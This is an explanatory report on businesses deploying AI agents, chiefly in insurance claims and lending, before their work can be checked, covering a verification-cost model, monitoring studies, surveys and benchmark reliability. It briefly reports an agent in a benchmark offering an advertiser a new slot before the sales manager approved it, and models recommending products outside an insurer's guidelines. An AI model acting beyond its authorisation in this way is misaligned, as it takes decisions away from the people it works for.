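# Deploying AI agents in businesses before their work can be verified

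## What does it mean to deploy an AI agent before its work can be checked?

Businesses have begun to give AI agents work that claims adjusters, loan officers and inspectors used to do. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write documents). It uses software tools to carry out tasks of several steps, with little or no human direction between steps. An agent can settle an insurance claim in minutes, but an expert may need most of an afternoon to check whether it settled the claim correctly. For some decisions, the evidence needed to check them never becomes available.

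Verification means establishing, by any method, whether finished work is correct. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes it as "post-hoc measurement", which means finding out after the fact how things really stood. The cost to verify is what it costs to establish that one output is right, including the wait for the truth to emerge. The verification gap is the work that agents can do cheaply but the firm cannot afford to check. The paper builds an economic model around a similar gap. A firm deploys an agent before its work can be checked when the firm lets the agent's decisions inside this gap take effect.

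That firm may well have tested the agent first. An insurer can run an agent on 500 old claims, like the results, and still have no affordable way to tell whether it handled the next claim correctly.

### One water-damage claim

Suppose a homeowner comes back from a weekend away to a soaked kitchen floor because a pipe joint under the sink has given way. Like many home insurance policies, theirs covers a sudden escape of water but excludes damage from a slow leak. The homeowner sends the insurer photographs, a plumber's note and a flooring quote for $8,400, and the insurer passes the file to an AI agent.

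The agent follows the usual steps of claims work, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes as confirming that the policy covers the loss, valuing the loss, and paying or denying the claim. Insurers already automate some of these steps. At the US home insurer Hippo, a voice agent takes the first report of a loss, and agentic AI then sorts claims, reviews documents, flags possible fraud and writes summaries, according to EMARKETER's *Hippo debuts AI-driven claims workflow*. The agent in the example goes further and handles the claim through to payment.

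The agent starts by reading the file. A clerk can check the facts it extracted against the documents in a few minutes. Omissions are harder to catch. If the plumber's note mentions corrosion in its last line and the agent's summary leaves that out, the clerk will notice only by reading the whole file, which takes about as much effort as doing the work. The documents may also describe the kitchen inaccurately. Checking that would require inspecting the pipe, which the plumber has probably thrown away.

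Next the agent interprets the policy, for example by deciding whether "sudden" covers a joint that seeped for three weeks and then burst. Its interpretation can be checked against an experienced adjuster's reading of the same clause or, if the dispute goes that far, a court's ruling. Adjusters do not always agree. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test built from 3,780 synthetic claim files in car, property and health insurance, four claims experts worked through a sample in pairs, and the two members of each pair gave the same answer to about 91% of the yes-or-no questions. Six language models were also tested on the files. They did worst at determining what happened and what caused it, which is the question that decides this claim. They got it right in 70% to 76% of cases, compared with almost 98% for the experts.

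Then the agent sets a sum. Adjusters usually do this line by line in an estimating program such as Xactimate. The contractor's final bill gives some evidence of whether the sum was right, but it shows what the contractor charged, which may differ from what the damage required. Some damage, such as rot under the floorboards, also stays hidden until work begins. The same thing happens with cars. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026), an analyst at the research firm J.D. Power says that when a repair shop finds damage that an AI estimate missed, getting the insurer's answer on the extra work can take five or six days.

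Readers can tell little about the quality of an estimate by looking at it. Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims firm, told Jergler about building a tool that produced estimates in about 30 seconds, and put its accuracy on roofs at 90% to 95%. Wieneke also found that the right instructions could make an AI system halve or triple the estimate for the same work. An $8,400 floor could therefore be estimated at $4,200 or $25,200, and both estimates would be neat lists of materials and labor.

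Last, the agent pays or refuses the claim. The insurer can easily confirm from the bank record that the payment matches the decision, but whether the decision was right depends on the three earlier steps. Unless it investigates, the insurer is more likely to learn of wrongful refusals than of overpayments, because a homeowner who was wrongly refused may complain, while one who received $3,000 too much has no reason to report it.

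A correct final decision doesn't prove that the steps before it were correct. In *InsClaimBench*, between 48% and 67% of cases, depending on the model, combined a correct pay-or-refuse decision with at least one wrong answer about an underlying rule. The models answered the rule questions and the final question in separate requests, so these figures show inconsistent answers rather than errors within a single chain of reasoning. In practice, though, such errors could harm customers. Suppose the agent refuses the kitchen claim because it misread the policy's start date, when the proper reason was a slow leak. The refusal is correct, but the same misreading could make the agent refuse a valid claim from the next customer whose policy has that date format.

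Small errors also add up over a case. The best model judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly but got every applicable rule right in only 36.9% of cases. Each file contains about 23 rule judgments, so if errors were independent, about 35% of cases would be fully correct (0.955²³ ≈ 0.35), which is close to the observed result. Accuracy on single steps can therefore make an agent seem far more reliable on whole cases than it is.

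### Agents, predictive models and rules

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two developers' definitions. OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by its working loop, in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats.

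AI agents vary in how much they decide alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only products that perform most of their tasks independently, but these may still depend on a person for critical decisions. An insurer could truthfully say that an agent handles its water-damage claims even if a human adjuster approves every payment. Any account of an agent's success or failure therefore needs to include what people still did.

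Predictive models and rule-based automation are older kinds of system that do similar work in business. A predictive model is a statistical system that gives a score or forecast and takes no action itself. For the kitchen claim, it might return a 12% probability of fraud. Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, for example to pay any claim under $1,000 if the premium is up to date and the customer has made no other claim that year. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines both "predictive model" and "algorithm" in its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI (NAIC, 2023). The bulletin defines an algorithm as a set of rules that gives a prescribed result, and it has no separate definition of an agent.

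Most of the long record of automated decisions in insurance and lending comes from these older systems. That record is a good precedent because the conditions are much the same: a firm relies on a machine's output at high volume, checking costs money, staff get used to approving what the screen shows, and many of the people affected never object. A firm would benefit from knowing what went wrong, and who noticed, before it repeats the arrangement with a newer machine.

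It does not establish how often agents err. Anyone with access to a written rule can read it, and the same inputs will give the same result every time. A predictive model produces one kind of number, which analysts can compare with thousands of past outcomes. An agent reads free text, chooses its next step based on what it has just found, and may respond differently to a small change in wording. That could make it worse than a rule, or better, because it can take account of a letter from the homeowner that a rule-based system cannot use.

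US bank regulators make the same distinctions. *Model Risk Management* (2026), joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other federal agencies, covers systems that use statistical, economic or financial methods to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators evidently did not think that practices developed for credit scores would work for agents without further work.

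### Five ways to check

Firms have five main ways to check an agent's work, which differ a good deal in strength and price. A fixed test, such as *InsClaimBench*, gives the agent cases with known answers, usually before deployment. In human review, a person examines the agent's output before it takes effect. In sampling, the firm re-examines a fraction of the finished cases to estimate the error rate of the rest.

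The firm can also let the decision stand and see whether the borrower repays or the repaired pipe holds. Or it can have a second AI system review the first one's work, at a small fraction of the cost of a human reviewer. Several of these methods predate agents. For example, the NAIC bulletin suggests that insurers compare a model's performance during development with its performance on later data, or measure it against expert review.

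### How long the truth takes

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the evidence that shows whether it was right. Catalini and colleagues call it feedback latency, and their examples range from a compiler error, which takes milliseconds, to a venture capital investment, which takes years. Business decisions fall throughout that range, and some have even longer delays.

Take a program that does not compile, meaning that the computer cannot translate it into a form it can run. The agent that wrote it gets an error message almost at once, often with a line number, and can try again before anyone else has seen the mistake. (A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so even here the quick evidence covers only one kind of error.)

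Loan approvals take much longer to check. If a loan defaults after two years, an agent that approves 200 loans every working day will have approved about 100,000 by then. One default is also weak evidence that the agent chose badly, since a sensible lender expects some good-looking loans to fail. The lender has to wait until enough loans have run their course to compare the number of failures with the number it expected, and by then it may have replaced the agent with a newer version that has no track record.

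If nobody appeals a mistaken refusal, the error stays hidden unless somebody reopens the file. The homeowner reads the letter, assumes the insurer knows the policy, and pays for the floor. In the insurer's records, the case looks the same as a correct refusal, and if the insurer measures its accuracy by counting successful appeals, the case counts as correct.

A delay in checking an agent's work harms the firm even when nobody is doing any checking, because the firm remains answerable for an error while it goes undetected, and the agent has time to repeat it.

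### One flaw, many cases

A clerk who misreads a number on the kitchen claim gets one claim wrong. Haverty and Lamparelli, who work with insurers on their operations, make this point about underwriting, which is deciding whom to insure and on what terms: an underwriter's mistake used to affect one policy, but a flawed model or a bad software update can now cause the same mistake in thousands before anyone notices.

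An agent sends every claim to the same language model with the same instructions, so if the model misreads the slow-leak exclusion, the error is likely to affect every claim in which that exclusion comes up. Results from *InsClaimBench* suggest that errors do cluster around particular rules, which an average over all the rules hides. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which had 95.5% accuracy on rules overall, misjudged whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion in 44% of the property cases that raised the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got a different property rule wrong 77% of the time.

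AI agents and people differ here only in degree. A bad training manual can give a whole office the same mistaken idea, and a clerk with a bad habit will repeat it for years. But clerks differ from one another, so a customer refused by one may get a different answer from another. A shared error is easier to fix, but only after the firm finds it. The firm can then correct it once and search its records for every case affected.

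### Unverified work and wrong work

Work is unverified when nobody has established whether it is correct, and most of it may be fine. A firm with 10,000 unchecked decisions might have 50 wrong ones or 3,000. Without a basis for choosing between those numbers, it can't judge how much money to set aside or which customers to call. Neither a lack of complaints nor a lack of checks is evidence of how accurate the decisions were.

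When somebody measures an agent's error rate, the fair comparison is with the people it replaced. The law already suggests this comparison, since according to the NAIC bulletin, insurers' decisions must not be inaccurate or arbitrary, whatever tools they use. If an agent gets 8% of claims wrong, customers as a group are better off if the adjusters got 12% wrong and worse off if they got 3% wrong. Many firms do not know which case applies to them because they never systematically re-examined their adjusters' work. Published error rates for claims handlers in everyday practice are hard to find.

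*InsClaimBench* offers a partial substitute. Its experts made the right pay-or-refuse decision in 96.8% of the cases they reviewed, and the six models did so in 74% to 80% of all cases. This wide gap probably overstates the difference in a real claims department. The experts had the text of the relevant rules, which the models lacked when they made the final decision. The experts were also paid to review carefully and had no queue of other claims waiting. The models answered isolated questions, whereas a deployed agent could look things up and return to an earlier step, and stronger models were on the market by the end of the year. However, the files were synthetic and tidy, while real claims arrive with missing pages and contradictory dates, which would make the work harder for both people and models.

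Even a reliable figure for the human error rate would not fully settle the comparison with an AI agent, because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Two offices can each get 5% of claims wrong, one through scattered mistakes and the other by wrongly refusing nearly everyone with a particular kind of leak. In the second office, the losses fall on one group of customers, and a single correction would stop them.

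## Why do firms deploy agents they cannot check, and how common is it?

Catalini and colleagues use a model to explain why an insurer that cannot afford to check an agent's decisions might still use the agent instead of keeping its adjusters. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of finding out whether the machine did it properly. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of doing the task, but checking still takes an experienced person and often a long wait.

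### The two costs

The model treats the economy as a continuous line of tasks, each with a label i between 0 and 1. Having an agent do task i costs

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the task's "intrinsic information entropy", roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to do the task. Reading the date on a plumber's invoice has a low H_i, and setting a company's strategy has a high one. K_C is the stock of computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is private knowledge, such as an insurer's archive of settled claims. If computing power grows tenfold and nothing else changes, every task costs a tenth as much to automate.

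Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here S_nm is the checker's experience, w(S_nm) is the wage at that level of experience, and t_fb(i) is the feedback delay. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran adjuster can often tell that an estimate is wrong without waiting for a contractor to open up the floor. But veterans also charge more. If doubling the experience raises the hourly wage from $50 to $120, checking becomes 20% more expensive, since 120/2 is 60. Catalini and colleagues call this problem "verification cost disease".

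Taken literally, the formula multiplies a wage by two years for a loan that may default in two years, although nobody spends that long reviewing the file. The delay represents the time during which somebody is responsible for an undetected error. So c_H includes a price for bearing risk as well as a price for labor, which makes it hard to estimate.

A firm gains from using an agent when the agent's cost, c_A, is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task. It can afford to check the work when the cost of checking, c_H, is below its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two tests sort tasks into four zones. The percentages below are invented.

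| | The firm can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone (35%) | Runaway Risk Zone (25%) |
| **A person is cheaper than an agent** | Human Artisan Zone (15%) | Pure Tacit Zone (25%) |

The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that pass both tests. It is s_v = ∫ 1[c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B] di, where i runs from 0 to 1 and the bracketed term is 1 for a task that passes both tests and 0 otherwise. In the table, s_v is 35%. Agents are worth using for 60% of tasks (m_A), and people can affordably check 50% (m_H). The measurability gap, Δm = m_A − m_H, is therefore 10 percentage points.

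That 10% understates unchecked work because it subtracts the artisan tasks, which people can check but agents don't do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk depends on m_A − s_v, which is 25% here. This 25% is the Runaway Risk Zone, which corresponds to the verification gap.

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top row, but not from the right column to the left. Automation may even push some tasks to the right. Adjusters learn to judge difficult claims by handling routine ones, so an insurer that gives the routine claims to an agent trains fewer adjusters. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their equations, experience grows with time spent on routine work or simulated practice and otherwise decays at a steady rate. An insurer that stops hiring trainees saves money this year but may have few people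 left in ten years who can recognize a slow leak from a photograph.

The paper's central claim is that deploying agents in the Runaway Risk Zone becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The paper models this harm as X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a, where L_a is the amount of agent labor in use, τ measures how closely the agents keep to what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s_v is the verified share of the tasks agents actually do. With the invented shares, 25 out of 60, or about 42%, of agent work goes unverified. If τ is 0.97, the harm equals 0.03 × 0.42, or about 1.3% of all agent labor.

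### An invented claims department

A small example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Handling a claim costs an insurer $40 when a person does it and $1 when an agent does. Full review by an adjuster costs another $15 and, for now, catches every error. The agent gets 3% of claims wrong, and each error costs the claimant $1,000. One error in ten comes back to the insurer through a complaint or a lawsuit and costs it $1,500, of which $1,000 reimburses the claimant and $500 pays for handling.

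Without review, the insurer pays an average of $5.50 per claim, $1 for the agent and $4.50 for returned errors (3% × 10% × $1,500). Claimants lose an average of $30 per claim and recover $3, for a net loss of $27. With review, the insurer pays $16 per claim and claimants lose nothing.

Review costs $15 per claim and would prevent $31.50 of losses, but only $4.50 of those losses fall on the insurer, so the insurer saves $10.50 a claim by skipping review. Over 100,000 claims a year, it saves $1.05 million, and 2,700 people each lose $1,000. In the model's terms, the $4.50 is the insurer's verification budget, B. Because review costs more than B, the claim falls in the Runaway Risk Zone. If the insurer had to bear the claimants' losses too, B would be $31.50 and the claim would move to the Safe Industrial Zone without any change to the agent or the adjusters.

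If the reviewer catches every error, review breaks even when a third of errors would otherwise come back to the firm, because 3% × 1/3 × $1,500 is $15, the cost of review. But people tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking (automation bias). If the reviewer caught only half of the errors, review would break even only when two-thirds would otherwise come back.

The insurer's records make the agent look more accurate than it is. Managers hear about only three of the thirty errors in every 1,000 claims. If they judge the agent by complaints, they will put its accuracy at 99.7% instead of 97%.

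The insurer has less reason to check if it profits from the errors. So far the claimant's $1,000 loss has been money that nobody gains, such as a hotel bill while the kitchen is unusable. Suppose instead that every error is a $1,000 underpayment. The insurer keeps the money unless the claimant complains, and a complaint costs it only $500 in handling, because it already owed the $1,000. If every underpaid claimant complained, handling would cost an average of $15 a claim (3% of $500), the same as review. If fewer complain, the insurer makes more money by not checking.

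Using an agent and reviewing all its work still costs this insurer $24 less than using a person. But a competitor that skips the review could undercut the insurer, because it would handle claims for $10.50 less.

### What might hold a firm back

Catalini and colleagues derive their results from assumptions, so their equations cannot show how much of today's work falls in each zone. Some of the assumptions are severe. In the production equation, for example, unverified agent work adds nothing to useful output. Yet in the invented claims department, 97% of unreviewed decisions are right, and most customers get the correct sum sooner than they would from an adjuster. The model therefore leaves out a benefit that gives firms one more reason to deploy unchecked agents.

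The claim about private gain also depends on the harm falling on someone other than the firm, which isn't always the case. One of the paper's precedents is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after an algorithmic pricing model overvalued houses. This was a predictive model rather than an AI agent, and the paper does not discuss how much Zillow's staff still decided. Zillow bought the houses itself, so it risked its own money when the model overvalued them. A lender that keeps its loans also bears the risk when its agent approves bad borrowers. But when the agent turns down good borrowers, the harm falls largely on them, and they may never learn of the mistake.

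Liability and reputation can make review worth its cost even when customers bear the first loss. If one error in ten comes back to the hypothetical insurer, review saves money once each of those errors costs it more than $5,000, as a lawsuit or a bad news story easily could. Agents also tend to repeat the same mistake, so one proven error may lead a court or regulator to reopen every similar file. Suppose the insurer sees a 26% chance of having to reopen all its errors at $1,500 each, and otherwise expects the usual 10% to come back. It then expects, on average, about a third of errors to return (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.10 ≈ 0.33), which is the rate at which review breaks even. Whether firms check their agents may therefore depend heavily on whether they expect to get caught. Liability insurers could put a price on the same risk.

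In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They list regulation, professional norms and organizational inertia among the things that slow firms down. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow adoption in consequential uses. If they are right, banks and insurers will often hold back even when nobody forces them to.

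Both accounts could be correct. Kapoor and colleagues describe how fast industries change, while Catalini and colleagues describe the financial incentives of a firm that already has a working agent. An industry could adopt agents slowly and still fail to check the ones it adopts. The accounts disagree about what happens when someone in a firm's compliance or legal department asks how anyone will know that the agent is right. Kapoor and colleagues' view implies that this question often stops or delays the project. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the question matters only if the answer affects the firm's costs.

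Competition is said to push firms to deploy agents they can't check, but there is little direct evidence of this. In a viewpoint article, INFORMS (2025), the professional society for operations research, describes organizations as caught between competitive pressure to deploy agents and the risk of releasing systems they can't monitor. It quotes Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data and AI company Databricks, asking of an agent at work, "how do we know how it's doing?" The article gives a commentator's impression of firms in general, and Ghodsi has a commercial interest because Databricks sells the infrastructure that agents run on. It would be much stronger evidence if a firm, such as an insurer, told its investors that it had released an agent early because a rival had done so.

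The wish to save labor is better documented. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in use or in pilots. When asked why they had built agents, 80% of respondents cited higher productivity, 72% cited fewer hours of human work, and only 12% cited reducing risk. A firm with these motives has reason to deploy an agent even without competitors.

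### What studies of working agents have found

Pan and colleagues also offer some of the best evidence that firms limit how they use agents. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams in depth, and 16 of the 20 agents followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and others worked in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage) until their output passed rule-based checks. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, where errors mattered less and an expert was close by.

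One of these agents resembles the insurance example, but it works on the clinicians' side, helping them prepare requests for an insurer's approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model scores how confident it is in each result. Experts then review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest. Even so, the team learns about some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Pan and colleagues contrast this with coding agents, which can compile a program and run its tests within minutes. They suggest that the lack of such quick feedback elsewhere may explain why so many teams rely on human judgment.

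The study's best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered that question, so the figure represents about 23 systems. It counts both agents that experts help test during development and agents whose output people approve in daily use, so it does not measure the share of agents' output that a person checks.

In the same study, however, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with the people or software that did the work before. The rest would struggle to tell whether the agent makes more mistakes than the people or software it replaced.

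The sample probably leans toward careful teams, because Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments and found many participants through their own professional networks. A company that had connected an agent to its payment system without checking its work would also have had little reason to volunteer for an interview. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and they warn against reading their percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

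Usage logs don't rely on volunteers, but the company that holds them usually also sells the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of software, such as opening a file or sending an email. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

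These percentages count individual actions, which makes agents look less risky than a count of finished jobs would. If a claims agent makes 124 calls to read documents and look up prices, then one call to send a payment, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, even though every claim involves an irreversible payment. Claude itself also classified the actions. Anthropic could not see everything that customers did with the output, so a person may have reviewed work that looked fully automatic.

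People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Supervision also changes with experience. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving everything to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers, who can read the code and run it, but an insurance adjuster watching an agent settle a claim would have no comparable way to test the result.

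Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Catalini and colleagues' model would predict this, since agents should spread first where their work is easy to check. It also means that the best data on supervision come from the field where supervision is least needed. Newer academic work also concentrates on software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with software developers about how they test an agent's output and when they step in.

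In most published cases outside software, people still make the final judgment. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how DBS Bank uses 70 to 80 narrowly specialized agents to work on a credit memo, the document that supports a lending decision, while staff remain responsible for the final analysis. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the power grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lorica cautions that most such accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves.

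A firm need not review every case, and how much review it needs depends on the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from a clinical audit to find the cheapest level of human review that would meet a reliability target. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. At the invented insurer's price of $15 a review, supervising the slightly more accurate agent would cost $5.88 a claim, about a third more than the $4.44 for the other.

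### What the surveys report

Company surveys reach far more firms than these studies, but their questions are vaguer, and many of their sponsors have something to sell. KPMG, an audit and advisory firm, polled executives for its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) and announced the results in *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). ChapsVision, a software vendor, published *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026). FutureCIO's *Study finds 86% of enterprises have deployed AI agents* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Boomi. Boomi sells software for connecting company data, and its chief executive blames the lack of trust in agents on badly connected data.

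Some surveys cover checking as well as adoption. VentureBeat, a technology news site, polled its readers in June 2026 for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, covers a later round from August. Two other surveys concern IT departments. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) gives results from Riverbed, which sells network monitoring tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports on how IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages.

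| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, April–May 2026 | 204 US business leaders | More than 50% are deploying agents |
| ChapsVision, 2026 | 740 senior leaders at very large companies | 51% have agents in live production |
| FutureCIO, for Boomi, July 2026 | Enterprises | 86% are past the pilot stage; 34% trust their agents' actions |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 157 respondents at firms with 100 or more employees | 66% allow some releases without human review or are building toward it |
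| Plumb, for VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 respondents | 27% already allow this for some low-risk agents; another 20% are building toward it |
| The Agile Brand Guide, for Riverbed, October 2026 | Organizations worldwide | 90% plan to pursue autonomous IT; 77% require human approval |
| Pogorelec, October 2026 | IT professionals | 62% use agents to diagnose outages; 56% cannot measure the quality of the output |

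VentureBeat's August round made news because the share of firms that allow unreviewed releases, or plan to, seemed to have fallen from 75% in July to 56%. Both figures leave out firms that have no autonomous agents. Among all 140 August respondents, the share was 47%. The fall may still be real, because although more of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The share of agent-using firms that expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. However, the two rounds surveyed separate groups of volunteers, and Plumb notes that the results may not hold for companies in general.

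A "release" here means putting new code or a system change into live use with only automated tests as a check. A firm that allows this might still not let an agent refuse a homeowner's claim, and the surveys do not cover claim refusals.

The surveys suggest that passing a company's own tests is weak evidence that an agent will work for customers. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, another account of the June survey, reports that half of the firms had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal evaluation and then failed in front of customers. A quarter had done so more than once. In August, 61% of firms that test before release reported such a failure. VentureBeat reported that only about a quarter of the June respondents ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, so the failures they knew about were probably the obvious ones.

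### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what people count. An insurer might have 40 agents, of which 39 draft letters and summaries for staff to approve and one updates the help pages on the company's website by itself. It would tell KPMG that it deploys agents and tell VentureBeat that it allows some releases without human review. It could also say, with some justification, that it requires human approval, and a person would be in the loop for nearly all of its tool calls. All of these answers would be true, yet the company could look reckless in one survey and cautious in another.

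The figures also depend on what counts as an agent. ChapsVision reports its 51% under a heading about an adoption "misconception", since executives may call a chatbot or a scripted workflow an agent. Pan and colleagues interviewed engineers who knew exactly what they had built, yet most of the systems followed a fixed plan, and a strict definition might exclude some of them. Tightening the definition would lower the adoption figures, but it might raise the share of agents that work without review, because the most closely supervised systems would be excluded first.

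Survey results also depend on who answers. A chief executive knows the company's strategy but may never have seen the agent run, while an engineer who knows one system well may not know what the claims department bought last month. The sponsors' interests are harder to allow for. Companies that sell monitoring or data software benefit from a finding that agents are widespread and distrusted, which is roughly what several of these surveys found. The finding may still be true, but the sponsors' interest in it is a reason to put more weight on Pan and colleagues' interviews and on the less flattering details in the logs.

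Based on these figures, roughly half of large companies seem to use something they call an agent, and most seem to keep a person involved somewhere. Only a minority appear to deliberately let agents act without review, mostly on low-risk work. None of the surveys measures the share of claims, loans or inspections that take effect unchecked, the figure needed to support Catalini and colleagues' argument.

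Counting the firms that require human approval would not show how many deploy agents they cannot check, because a person can approve work without being able to judge it. An IT team could require approval for every change its agent proposes and still be among the 56% that cannot measure how good those proposals are.

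## How well do the available ways of checking work?

A required check protects customers only if it finds errors, and researchers have measured how often the common checks do. The slowest is waiting to see how a decision turns out. This is accurate when the outcome can be observed, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Testing, sampling, human review and review by a second AI system give an answer sooner, and some software can be checked by mathematical proof.

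### Tests before launch

A test on cases with known answers can rule an agent out before it affects any customers. If an agent gets only 70% of old claims right, an insurer should not let it settle new ones alone. A good score is harder to interpret, partly because errors compound over the steps of a task, as they did over the rules in *InsClaimBench*. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, the agent completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 67% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 82%, and reaching 95% would take about 99.7% per step.

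Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. An agent that gets an error message from a database can try again, which raises its success rate. But it gets no error message when it misreads a plumber's note, and everything it does afterwards is based on the misreading.

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent that has solved a task would solve it again. Many researchers now run each task several times and report both the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of k runs (pass@k) and the share it solves in all k runs (pass^k).

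*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but when given four tries at each of the four variants, they got all 16 answers right 86% of the time on average. Most of this drop came from adding the variants, since these models answered the same question correctly four times in a row 94% to 98% of the time.

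If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. The researchers had picked questions that some earlier model had failed, and they tested single answers, so the figures do not apply directly to agents. People working alone got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on one try, but nobody measured how consistent the people were.

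Agents doing simulated office work are much less consistent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a workday in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing their colleagues. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three. In one task, it played a TV programming director after a schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. It did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

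*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 58.3% on a single attempt and 46.9% every time, so it was dependable on most of the tasks it could do.

If an agent always fails the same tasks, a firm can identify them and give them to people. If it fails at random, no kind of task is safe to leave unchecked, although running each case twice and comparing the answers would expose many of the errors.

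Running a case twice does not expose an error that the agent makes both times, and most errors in mortgage work seem to be of this kind. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven models on questions that loan staff had asked a chatbot about applicants' finances. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. The paper used two sets of documents for each question and answer. When Gemini got the first set wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right.

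When Toles and colleagues asked models which deposits might be of foreign origin, the models flagged 74% of transfers from senders with non-English names and 16% of those from senders with English names. An error like this could expose a lender to a discrimination claim. If the models gave the same answers when the test was repeated, they would only look more reliable.

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on 300 tasks in which they assisted a simulated underwriter. Between 30% and 90% of the answers were correct, depending on the model, and success rates fell by up to 20% when models had to succeed on repeated runs. In 58% to 66% of the tasks about products, two of OpenAI's smaller models recommended insurance products that were not in the insurer's guidelines.

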